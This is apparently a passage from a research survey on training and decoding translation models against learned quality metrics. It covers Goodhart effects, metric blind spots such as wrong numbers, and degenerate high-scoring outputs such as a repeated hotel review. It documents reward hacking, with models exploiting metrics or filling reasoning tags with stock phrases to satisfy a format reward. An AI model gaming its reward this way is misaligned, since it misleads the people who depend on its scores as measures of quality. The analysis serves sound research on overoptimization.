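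The group average is also noisy. With eight outputs, its standard error is about 35% of the spread between outputs ($1/\sqrt{8}$). In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this noise by having the model write eight drafts of a translation and edit each one eight times. A draft's reward is the average reward of its edited versions. Edits of the same draft score more alike than independent translations do, so the average of eight edits is steadier. However, GRPO still divides by the spread within each group, which enlarges the small differences between those edits, as in the example above. Some of the benefit may instead come from judging each draft by eight scores.

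### What different rewards produce

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, provide better evidence that the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with GRPO on 13,130 sentence pairs between English and Chinese, in groups of eight outputs. One version had BLEU as its reward, another COMETKiwi, and a third the sum of the two. xCOMET played no part in training and served as an outside judge. There were no human ratings. These are the English–Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

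| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

All three runs used the same model, data and algorithm, but BLEU differed by 17 points between the first two. Sharpening the model's distribution could not alone explain that difference. In the other direction, from Chinese into English, training with the BLEU reward raised BLEU by 5 points and lowered both COMETKiwi and xCOMET by almost 3.

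The version trained on COMETKiwi alone outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on COMETKiwi (72.07 to 70.39) and on xCOMET (79.37 to 78.24), but its BLEU score was 15 points lower. Feng and colleagues interpret its style as faithful to the meaning but freer in wording. Freer wording could lower BLEU without harming quality, but the lower score could also reflect errors that neither learned metric detects. xCOMET isn't a fully independent check, since it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi. The version trained on the mixed reward avoided the drop in BLEU and scored higher on BLEU than the version trained on the BLEU reward.

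Feng and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0 because the penalty seemed to restrict the length of the model's responses and COMETKiwi rose about as much without it. But COMETKiwi was the reward, so the similar rise is evidence only about the score, which can mislead on its own. In *RIVAL*, for example, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a subtitle translator against a fixed reward model. The reward scores kept improving, but GPT-4o's assessment of the translations improved at first and then worsened.

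The reward in MT-R1-Zero also included a rule that did not use a metric. The model received a fixed penalty unless it wrote its reasoning between one pair of tags and the translation between another. Llama and Tower models often satisfied the rule by putting a stock phrase between the reasoning tags.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to translate from English into Finnish and Turkish, using COMETKiwi plus chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, as the reward. For the 8-billion-parameter model translating into Finnish, xCOMET, which was again not part of the reward, rose from 58.15 to 69.79 with plain GRPO and to 76.49 with their revision method. Both runs used 72 outputs per source sentence. GPT-5.2 rated the revision method's translation better on 627 of 998 Finnish examples and plain GRPO's better on 361. Gemini 3 Pro also favored the revision method, by 540 examples to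 310. Shen and colleagues report no comparison by human raters.

The Turkish results show how much a comparison can depend on the metric. On COMETKiwi, which made up half of its reward, the trained model matched DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger system (68.14 to 68.13). It trailed by 4 points on xCOMET (73.51 to 77.84) and by 8 points on chrF++, the other half of its reward. The claim that a small model has caught up with a large one therefore holds only on COMETKiwi.

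### Rewards for single tokens

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words were wrong. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used the error spans that xCOMET marks to give each token its own reward. A token outside any error gets 8, and one inside a minor, major or critical error gets 4, 2 or 1. They also tried MQM-style weights (0, −1, −5 and −25), but these gave a lower COMET score from English into French, 85.97 against 87.17. They attribute the difference to the abrupt jumps between the MQM weights, which can destabilize training. Because their own scheme gives every token a positive reward, even in a critical error, a longer translation could in principle collect more reward. They rely on PPO's clipping to limit this.

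The team trained NLLB, a dedicated translation model, to translate English into German. They compared token-level rewards with three alternatives: a single xCOMET score per sentence, CPO on pairs ranked by xCOMET, and supervised fine-tuning. Two professional translators then rated 200 sentences from 0 to 100.

| English–German system | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
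| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.97 | 72.57 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| CPO | 95.31 | 73.08 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 95.55 | 72.84 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| PPO, one reward per token | 96.18 | 75.16 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators preferred the two PPO systems to supervised fine-tuning, confirming that training on a learned metric had helped. They didn't confirm the advantage of token-level rewards, although COMETKiwi, which was not the reward, scored them more than 2 points higher. They ranked CPO last, below supervised fine-tuning, while xCOMET, COMETKiwi and BLEURT all scored it higher than fine-tuning. BLEU and the standard COMET metric matched the translators' judgment of CPO. With 200 sentences and two raters who used the scale so differently, the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the first translator's 5-point drop for CPO is less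 likely to be.

The token-level method had mixed results on lexical metrics. From English into French, it raised BLEU from 45.63 to 46.58 relative to supervised fine-tuning but lowered chrF from 67.59 to 60.07. The team tentatively suggests that token-level training reduces character-level accuracy.

A second human evaluation used longer texts, with 50 examples from each of four length ranges, and Tower, a translation model built on a large language model. This time the token-level version averaged 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-level version, and its lead was clearest on the longer texts.

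## Why optimization separates the score from quality

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A regressional effect arises because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a metric overrates some translations and underrates others at random. The highest-scoring of 100 decent candidates is probably better than average, but the metric probably also overrated it.

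An extremal effect arises when optimization reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone has observed the relationship between score and quality. The metric may have learned a simplification that works only in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may differ outside that range. COMET's high score for Ukrainian text in place of Russian would become an extremal effect if a search or training run produced such text. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply once the optimizer leaves the familiar range.

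A causal Goodhart effect occurs when the optimizer changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Strong translation systems tend to be both fluent and accurate, so fluency predicts accuracy in the human ratings, and a metric can learn to rely on it. Training a model to write more fluently then raises the score without fixing mistranslations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as its example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

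An adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. If a client pays a translation agency a bonus for high COMET scores, the agency has a reason to tune its system to COMET, even if that makes the translations worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. MBR decoding has no goals, so it can't cause an adversarial effect by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study adversarial effects because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the score, but it warned that later models might be.

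Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects. A regressional effect can occur with two ordinary candidates, while an extremal one also needs a search that reaches unusual text, through a large pool, a high sampling temperature or many rounds of training. Causal effects need an intervention that changes what the system writes, so they can occur in training but not in reranking. If reranking favors fluent candidates for the same mistaken reason, Manheim and Garrabrant count the result as regressional or extremal. In practice, the effects often occur together and can be hard to distinguish.

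*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because in the simplest regressional case the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse, and their correlation predicts exactly how much of the gain in score reflects a gain in quality.

### How much quality the best of *n* candidates gains

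Suppose a model samples $n$ translations of a sentence and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Let $m$ be a candidate's score and $q$ its quality, each in standard deviations from its average over the pool of possible samples. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$q = r\,m + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero, independent of $m$. Selection uses only $m$, so the average of $\varepsilon$ among the chosen translations is still zero. Let $e(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen translation then has

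$$\mathbb{E}[m] = e(n), \qquad \mathbb{E}[q] = r\,e(n)$$

$e(n)$ is about 1.4 for 8 candidates, 2.6 for 128 and 3.2 for 1,024. With 128 candidates and $r = 0.3$, the score rises by 2.6 standard deviations and quality by 0.8. Selecting on quality itself would raise quality by 2.6. These gains are averages, and about one in five chosen translations is still worse than the pool average.

In this model the average gain over the pool never becomes negative as long as $r$ is positive, and adding candidates always helps a little. But developers don't compare their systems with the pool average. They compare them with greedy decoding or beam search, which usually beats a random sample. If greedy output lies $g$ standard deviations above the pool average in quality, then

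$$\text{human gain} = r\,e(n) - g$$

With $r = 0.3$, $n = 128$ and $g = 1$, the human gain is −0.2. If greedy output is also one standard deviation above average on the metric, the metric gain is +1.6. The metric would show a large improvement where raters would find a slight decline, even if the metric has no blind spots and no output is degenerate. To match greedy decoding on human ratings, the system would need about 1,400 candidates at this correlation, or 28 at $r = 0.5$.

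The relevant $r$ is the correlation among one model's translations of one sentence. It is probably lower than the correlation across different systems, whose translations vary more in quality. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$. Then

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

If quality and the metric's errors have the same spread, $r$ is 0.71. If a better translation model halves the spread in quality and the metric's errors stay the same size, $r$ falls to 0.45, and the gain in the original units of quality, $r\,\sigma\,e(n)$, falls by more than two thirds. Reranking therefore improves a model's output much less when its samples are all about equally good.

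Real candidates fit this model only loosely. An MQM error total can't go below zero, so when most candidates are nearly perfect, selection can do little more than avoid the bad ones. Also, 128 samples with many near-duplicates offer less choice than 128 independent samples.

MBR decoding differs from plain best-of-$n$ because each candidate's score depends on the other candidates. We can still let $m$ be a candidate's average utility, but the error in $m$ then includes any extra score the candidate gets for sharing mistakes with most of the pool. Drawing more pseudo-references makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't remove this error.

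### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their analysis, a person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high on average, even if every option's estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example of three options that are all worth zero, with estimates whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With ten options, it rises to 1.54.

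The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on estimation error. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the person picks the best option 73% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment in this case as 0.54, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22.

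Shared errors also reduce the gap that selection creates between score and quality, because only errors that differ between candidates affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler mention competing plans for one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. Likewise, if a metric overrates every translation of a difficult sentence by the same amount, the same translation still wins.

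Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as noisy and pulls it toward a prior expectation. In the best-of-$n$ model, this means replacing $m$ with $r\,m$. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional effects are the easiest kind to correct for this reason. But multiplying every score by the same $r$ doesn't change their order, so the correction makes the quality estimate more accurate while the system still picks the same translation. It could change the choice only if developers knew that the metric was less reliable for some candidates, such as very free translations, than for others.

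### When a few errors are very large

In the best-of-$n$ model, a higher score implies higher expected quality, however extreme the score. This assumption can fail if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme error.

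In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that equals quality plus an independent error. They keep only the outputs that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the remaining outputs eventually returns to that of the whole population. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

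An invented example shows how a few gross errors can spoil a search that works well at first. Quality and ordinary error have the same spread, so $r = 0.71$. One candidate in 1,000 also contains something the metric overrates so much that the candidate outscores every ordinary one. The table gives the average quality of the chosen translation, in standard deviations above the pool average.

| Candidates | No gross errors | Overrated candidates of average quality | Overrated candidates 5 standard deviations below average |
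|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

A developer who tested with 8 candidates would rarely see an overrated one, but a pool of 1,024 contains at least one 64% of the time. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal determines which applies.

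A KL penalty like the one in GRPO doesn't necessarily prevent the score from rising without quality. Moving a small share $\alpha$ of a model's output onto text that originally had probability $p$ adds about $\alpha \log(\alpha/p)$ to the KL divergence from the original model. If that text scores $t$ points above average, raising the average score by 1 point takes $\alpha = 1/t$. With a heavy tail such as $p = 1/t^3$, the added divergence falls from 0.46 at $t = 10$ to 0.014 at $t = 1{,}000$. With a light tail such as $p = e^{-t}$, it rises from 0.77 to 0.99. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that under a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

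Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for chatbots, though not in translation metrics. One of the reward models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. They also ran a directed search for high-scoring token sequences, but producing the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The researchers conclude that the evidence is consistent with light tails, though they expect that future reward models could have heavy ones.

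Some translation metrics have a best possible score, such as 0 for MetricX-24, so their scores can't improve without limit as they do in these theorems. The pattern in the table can still occur, because a bad output only has to outscore the best ordinary candidate. A limited scale also makes the assumption that error is independent of quality less plausible, because the metric can't overrate a perfect translation but can greatly overrate a terrible one. Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that this assumption holds in practice.

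### Can one score serve both accuracy and naturalness?

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that even with a perfect measure of accuracy, there would still be a conflict between making a translation accurate and making it read naturally. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

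Flamich and colleagues define a system's accuracy as its average score on a metric that compares translations with the source or a reference. Naturalness is a property of the system's output as a whole. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its translations from text originally written in the target language. By this definition, a system that ignores its input and returns random sentences from German newspapers is perfectly natural. Let $A(N)$ be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least $N$. They prove that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ rises and that, for a broad class of ways to measure naturalness, the curve is concave. Near either extreme, each further gain in one quality therefore requires a larger loss of the other.

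The proof that $A(N)$ never rises is almost immediate, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. But it also allows a flat curve, which would mean no trade-off. A separate argument for a real trade-off is that avoiding one would require the most accurate system's texts to have exactly the same distribution as natural text, and nothing guarantees this. The argument is plausible because a system that maximizes a score will always use the higher-scoring of two wordings, even where human translators use both about equally often, so its output will be less varied than theirs. But it doesn't establish how large the trade-off is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and more pronounced between German and Japanese.

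To plot the curve, the team used Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 translations of each English–German test sentence from WMT 2024. They measured accuracy with chrF or COMET, and naturalness by the probability a small language model, Gemma 2, assigned to the text. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, and varied the weights. The curves fall and are concave, which they take as confirming the theory. However, picking by a weighted sum produces such a curve from any two scores that favor different candidates, so the shape is weak evidence for the theory.

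Human ratings provide a better test. Flamich and colleagues divided the MQM errors of the WMT 2024 systems into accuracy and fluency errors. Among the weaker systems, those with fewer errors of one type also had fewer of the other. Among the best systems, the relationship reversed, most clearly in translation from English into German and from Japanese into Chinese. Some of this reversal would appear even without a trade-off, because if two systems have nearly the same total, the one with fewer accuracy errors must have more fluency errors. Still, a system clearly best on both would have counted against the theory.

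The theory also leaves open whether accuracy or fluency suffers when a system optimizes a learned metric. Flamich and colleagues classify COMET as an accuracy metric, though they acknowledge that learned metrics also reward fluency. They cite an Unbabel system that was tuned to COMET and had strong accuracy, but its fluency suffered. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding may instead prefer fluent but inaccurate candidates. Both could be right if optimization harms whichever quality the metric measures less well.

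The mathematics therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. No system is likely to be perfect on both qualities, but a single score can still be a reasonable objective for a developer who accepts how it balances them. MQM sets this balance through its fixed error weights. Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting systems on two axes instead of ranking them by one number. The best reason to do so may be that an optimizer can raise a single total while making one of the two qualities worse.

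## Errors that learned metrics fail to penalize

The best-of-$n$ model treats a metric's errors as random noise, but some errors are systematic. A blind spot is a kind of mistake that a metric consistently penalizes too little, such as a wrong year in an otherwise good sentence. Averaging over more sentences reduces random error but not the error from a blind spot. A blind spot also differs from a degenerate output, which scores highly despite being worthless for its task. A translation with one wrong year is mostly usable, and its reader may never notice the mistake.

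### Why decoding exposes blind spots

Researchers can easily miss a metric's blind spot in a correlation study. If only 1 in 100 of the rated translations contains a wrong number, failing to penalize wrong numbers barely lowers the metric's agreement with the raters.

Researchers can test for these errors directly with a contrastive challenge set, which pairs each good translation with an incorrect one, by checking whether the metric scores the good one higher. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) covers 68 phenomena, from single-character changes to errors that take real-world knowledge to catch. But when the two translations differ only in one planted error, a metric passes even if that error lowers the score by just a thousandth of a point.

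The size of the penalty matters in decoding because candidates differ in many ways at once. Suppose one candidate has the right year but slightly clumsy wording, while another has the wrong year but reads better. If the metric deducts 0.04 for the wrong year and adds 0.10 for the better wording, decoding selects the candidate with the wrong year. Choosing among 100 samples involves many such comparisons for every sentence, including some that nobody would have thought to put in a challenge set.

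Translations that a metric selects from random samples can contain more wrong numbers than beam search output, even if the metric doesn't reward the error. If the metric ignored numbers completely, the selected translations would contain wrong numbers roughly as often as the random samples do, which is more often than beam search output does.

### Wrong numbers and names in COMET's choices

Amrhein and Sennrich proposed MBR decoding as a way to find blind spots in metrics and tried it on COMET. They trained a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model, each on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, they sampled 100 translations, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. They compared BLEU and chrF++ as utility metrics with two COMET models: wmt20-comet-da, trained on Direct Assessment ratings, and wmt21-comet-mqm, trained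 on MQM scores.

One German sentence is about a musician who left his band in 1970. With chrF++ as the utility metric, the chosen translation was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET, it was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The COMET translation is arguably smoother, but the year is wrong.

Amrhein and Sennrich counted such errors with a script that compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. They compared people's names with those in a human reference. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 100 for a perfect match.

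| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
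| MBR with wmt21-comet-mqm | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

Even the human translation scores below 100, because the script counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mismatch. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers in the MBR output by hand. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms regardless of the utility metric, while genuine errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with wmt20-comet-da and 16.6% with wmt21-comet-mqm. The evidence on names is weaker, since wmt20-comet-da did about as well as BLEU in translation into English.

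Decoding with the COMET model trained on MQM produced more than twice as many number errors as decoding with the one trained on Direct Assessment, so the more careful rating protocol didn't make the metric better at penalizing these errors here. Beam search, which uses no metric, had the best number scores of any decoding method. A team that uses COMET only to score beam search output will therefore encounter number errors less often than a team that decodes with COMET.

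### What a wrong number costs

Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much wmt20-comet-da penalizes each kind of error. They kept the 100 pseudo-references fixed and changed one detail at a time in a human translation. They added, deleted or substituted a digit in a number, or replaced the whole number, and made the same changes to the letters of names and of randomly chosen nouns. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns.

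For comparison, swapping one human translation of a sentence for another moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. An ordinary difference in wording can therefore easily affect the score more than a wrong number does.

The comparison with nouns is slightly unfair, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number. But the gap remains when whole words are replaced. Replacing a noun with another noun lowered the learned metric's score by 0.320 in English and 0.347 in German, while replacing a number with another number lowered it by 0.064 and 0.040. BLEU and chrF++ instead penalized changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns.

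The pseudo-references could have caused the small penalties, because samples differ from a candidate in so many ways that one wrong digit may barely change the score. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the test with two human references in place of the samples, this time altering the beam search output. The average penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. The penalty for an altered noun was still about five times that for an altered number, compared with six times before. COMET does somewhat better with true references, but pseudo-references can't be the only reason it penalizes wrong numbers and names so little.

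Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, represents different numbers with very similar vectors, and does the same for rare names. If so, COMET fails to penalize these errors for the same reason that learned metrics tolerate "draft" for "draught", since 1970 and 1980 occur in much the same contexts. This would also help explain why retraining COMET on synthetic number and name errors reduced the problem without removing it.

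The experiment covered only COMET and one language pair. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed nonsensical German compounds and polarity errors (such as a lost negation) among the chosen translations, but they didn't count them.

### Empty, wrong-language and other unusual input

Zouhar and colleagues tested the 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi on translations that working systems seldom produce, including empty ones. Under the Direct Assessment guidelines, an empty translation should score 0. From English into German, COMET gave empty translations an average of 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system's translations. The score also varied between source sentences, although an empty translation is equally useless for all of them.

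A score of 0.335 is still low enough that an empty string rarely beats a real translation. The worst case was CometKiwi on German-to-English translation, where the empty string scored higher than the real system's translation for 8 of 550 sentences, or 1.5%. In every other combination of metric and language pair counted, the rate was below 0.4%.

A more serious weakness is that COMET penalizes text in the wrong language too little, as already seen with Ukrainian in place of Russian. The size of the penalty depends on how similar the languages are. Russian in place of Ukrainian lowered the score by only 0.025, while Chinese in place of Russian lowered it by 0.317. Even the Chinese text scored higher than unrelated Russian sentences. CometKiwi cannot detect this error because it receives neither a reference nor any other indication of the intended language.

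Zouhar and colleagues showed that COMET can learn to reward features that have nothing to do with quality. They trained a version of it on translations with the year of the WMT competition added at the front. Human ratings in this data averaged 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. They then scored a single test set several times, changing only the year tag, and the average score was 0.737 with the 2019 tag and 0.749 with the 2021 tag. Real translations don't carry such tags, but a metric could presumably learn a similar association with a subject or style that happened to appear in highly rated translations. An optimizer could then raise the score by imitating that subject or style.

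### Which faults remain in newer metrics

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), one of four challenge sets in WMT's 2025 evaluation of metrics, revisited some of the same cases with newer metrics, mostly in translation from Japanese into Chinese. It tested whether each metric scored repetitive nonsense from early in a translation model's training below later, better outputs. It also included empty translations and, for 18 segments, compared a translation entirely in English with one that mixed English and Chinese.

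| Metric | Type | Ranking of very poor systems | Score for empty translations | English scored above the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | Fine-tuned encoder | Some mistakes | – | 17 of 18 |
| MetricX-25 | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Some mistakes | Middle of its range | 16 of 18 |
| Polycand-2 | COMET with other systems' translations as context | As expected | No clear pattern | 1 of 18 |
| mr7.2.1 | Prompted Gemma 3 | As expected | Mostly very low | 0 of 18 |
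| UvA-MT | Token probabilities from Gemma 3 | Scored the worst system like good ones | Very low | 17 of 18 |

Knowles and colleagues consider it an open question how a metric should score mixed-language text, but someone who reads only Chinese could use part of a mixed translation and none of an English one. MetricX-25's result is surprising because the metric can use the Chinese reference and takes the target language as a label. Its scores for empty translations are also higher than one might expect, given that *MetricX-24* describes adding artificial empty translations to the previous version's training data.

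Using a large language model doesn't guarantee a robust metric. Of these five metrics, mr7.2.1 is the closest to an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate a translation) and did best overall, but it gave some empty translations a score in the upper half of its range. UvA-MT also relies on a Gemma 3 model, but it scores a translation by how probable its tokens are. UvA-MT may have rated nonsense so highly because repetitive text is easy to predict.

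Knowles and colleagues also compared British and American spellings in 20 English sentences. CometKiwi was evenly split, but Polycand-2 scored the American version higher in 16 of them, and specifying British English as the target made no difference. The sample is small, but it shows the kind of slight, consistent bias that GRPO can turn into a strong training signal.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the other challenge sets. One of them, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

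Another set, GAMBIT+, pairs translations that differ only in the gender of a job title when the source doesn't specify it. All the metrics in the analysis scored the two versions differently, and most favored the masculine one overall, though often not for jobs such as nursing. The average gap ranged from under 4% for the Polycand variants to over 100% for UvA-MT. Both versions are valid translations, but if a system always keeps the higher-scoring candidate, even a small gap can determine the gender when the candidates are otherwise equal.

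The remaining set covers African languages, where agreement with human ratings was generally low. Correlations fell to around 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa, which suggests that the metric is unreliable for the whole language rather than for a particular type of error. None of the four sets specifically tested numbers or names, COMET's best-documented blind spot, so they don't establish whether MetricX-25 or LLM judges also miss those errors.

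A separate WMT task, in which metrics mark the errors in a translation, gives some indication of what xCOMET misses. From English into Russian, the largest version of xCOMET had a character-level recall of 8.5% against the errors that human raters had marked. A judge based on OpenAI's o3 reached 16.8%, but only 8.7% of what it marked matched the raters' errors, compared with 18.0% for xCOMET. A second human rater had a recall of only 27.6%, so some of the shortfall reflects disagreement about where errors begin and end. xCOMET's overall score doesn't depend only on the errors it marks, so an unmarked error may still lower the score.

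Newer metrics can also penalize better translations. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) added instructions about audience and intent to a translation prompt. An LLM judge then scored the translations higher, but their xCOMET scores fell by 0.014 to 0.049 in all five languages. The judge and xCOMET disagreed on 21–50% of translations of conversations and social media posts, but on only about 10% in formal domains. The paper found that xCOMET gave lower scores to better but more informal translations, and that the human references were rather formal. Optimizing for xCOMET could therefore make translated chat messages too formal.

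*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites work in which QE metrics favored literal translations of idioms, and other work in which an LLM judge tended to favor its own output. Using the same language model to write the candidates and choose among them could therefore introduce a new bias.

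## Worthless outputs that score highly

Degenerate outputs, such as a copy of the source or a sentence in the wrong language, are a small problem for reranking as long as the model rarely samples them. Training can make them common because it changes what the model samples.

### How a rare output takes over

Suppose 1 sample in 1,000 is worthless but outscores every ordinary translation. A system that reranks 8 samples will return a worthless output for 0.8% of sentences, and that share stays the same however many sentences it translates. Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the selected translations until it produces worthless outputs 0.8% of the time, then samples and selects again. If $p$ is the original share and $k$ the number of samples, the share after $t$ rounds is

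$$1-(1-p)^{k^t}$$

This gives 6% after the second round, 40% after the third and 98% after the fourth. A real model learns only part of what each round selects, so it should take longer, but the growth would still be slow at first and then sudden. Training can also spread a fault from one sentence to others. If a model gets high rewards for answering a few Chinese sentences in German, it may start answering others in German too.

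Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, used a genetic algorithm to search beyond a model's own samples without any training. The algorithm starts from 40 candidates per sentence, then replaces, adds and deletes words and splices candidates together for 300 generations, favoring high scorers. When a single metric guided the search, it found translations that scored high on that metric and low on held-out ones. COMET without a reference was much easier to exploit than COMET with one. Reranking the original 40 candidates with reference-free COMET lowered BLEU only from 30.1 to 29.5 and slightly raised BLEURT. A later version, described in *Thesis proposal* (2024), gave a held-out metric a small negative weight in order to find bad translations with high scores.

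### One hotel review for many sources

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* provides the clearest case of training that leads to degenerate output. The researchers trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, then fine-tuned them by minimum risk training on one metric at a time.

Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell by 100%. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and twice uses the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Another 386 outputs differed from this review only in one capital letter, so the two versions made up more than a third of the output.

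BLEURT scores a translation by comparing it with a reference. It gave one review high scores against three unrelated references: 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The researchers call such a text a universal translation.

They also found worthless outputs that score highly on BARTScore, which isn't a learned metric in the sense used here because its developers didn't train it on human ratings. It scores a text by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it. Training a German-to-English translation model on BARTScore produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!", including one output that repeated it 141 times. Training on a variant that measures how probable the reference is given the translation produced universal suffixes, which are strings that a model can append to a correct translation without lowering its score.

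Training did not collapse with BLEU, COMET, UniTE (a learned metric built on the same language model as COMET) or BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors. In English-to-German translation, training with COMET still lowered the BLEU score by 15%, and training with the two versions of UniTE lowered it by 32% and 39%. Some of that drop could be due to harmless rewording. COMET and UniTE scores mostly rose together, but the two metrics could share a defect, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a defect common to all the metrics.

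### Why these metrics failed

The researchers suggest that skewed training data explains BLEURT's universal translations. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, including near-identical sentences about clean and comfortable rooms, so the translation model could easily learn to produce such text. They also suspect that similar data influenced BLEURT's training.

This is a good explanation for why the output was about hotels, but it doesn't explain well why BLEURT scored it so highly. BLEURT training in the opposite direction, from German into English, used the same sentence pairs but lowered BLEU by only 1%. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment without the hotel reviews. BLEURT training also collapsed from English into Chinese, with a different corpus, and it halved BLEU from English into Finnish. None of the three directions into English collapsed. BLEURT may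 simply be less reliable for text in languages other than English.

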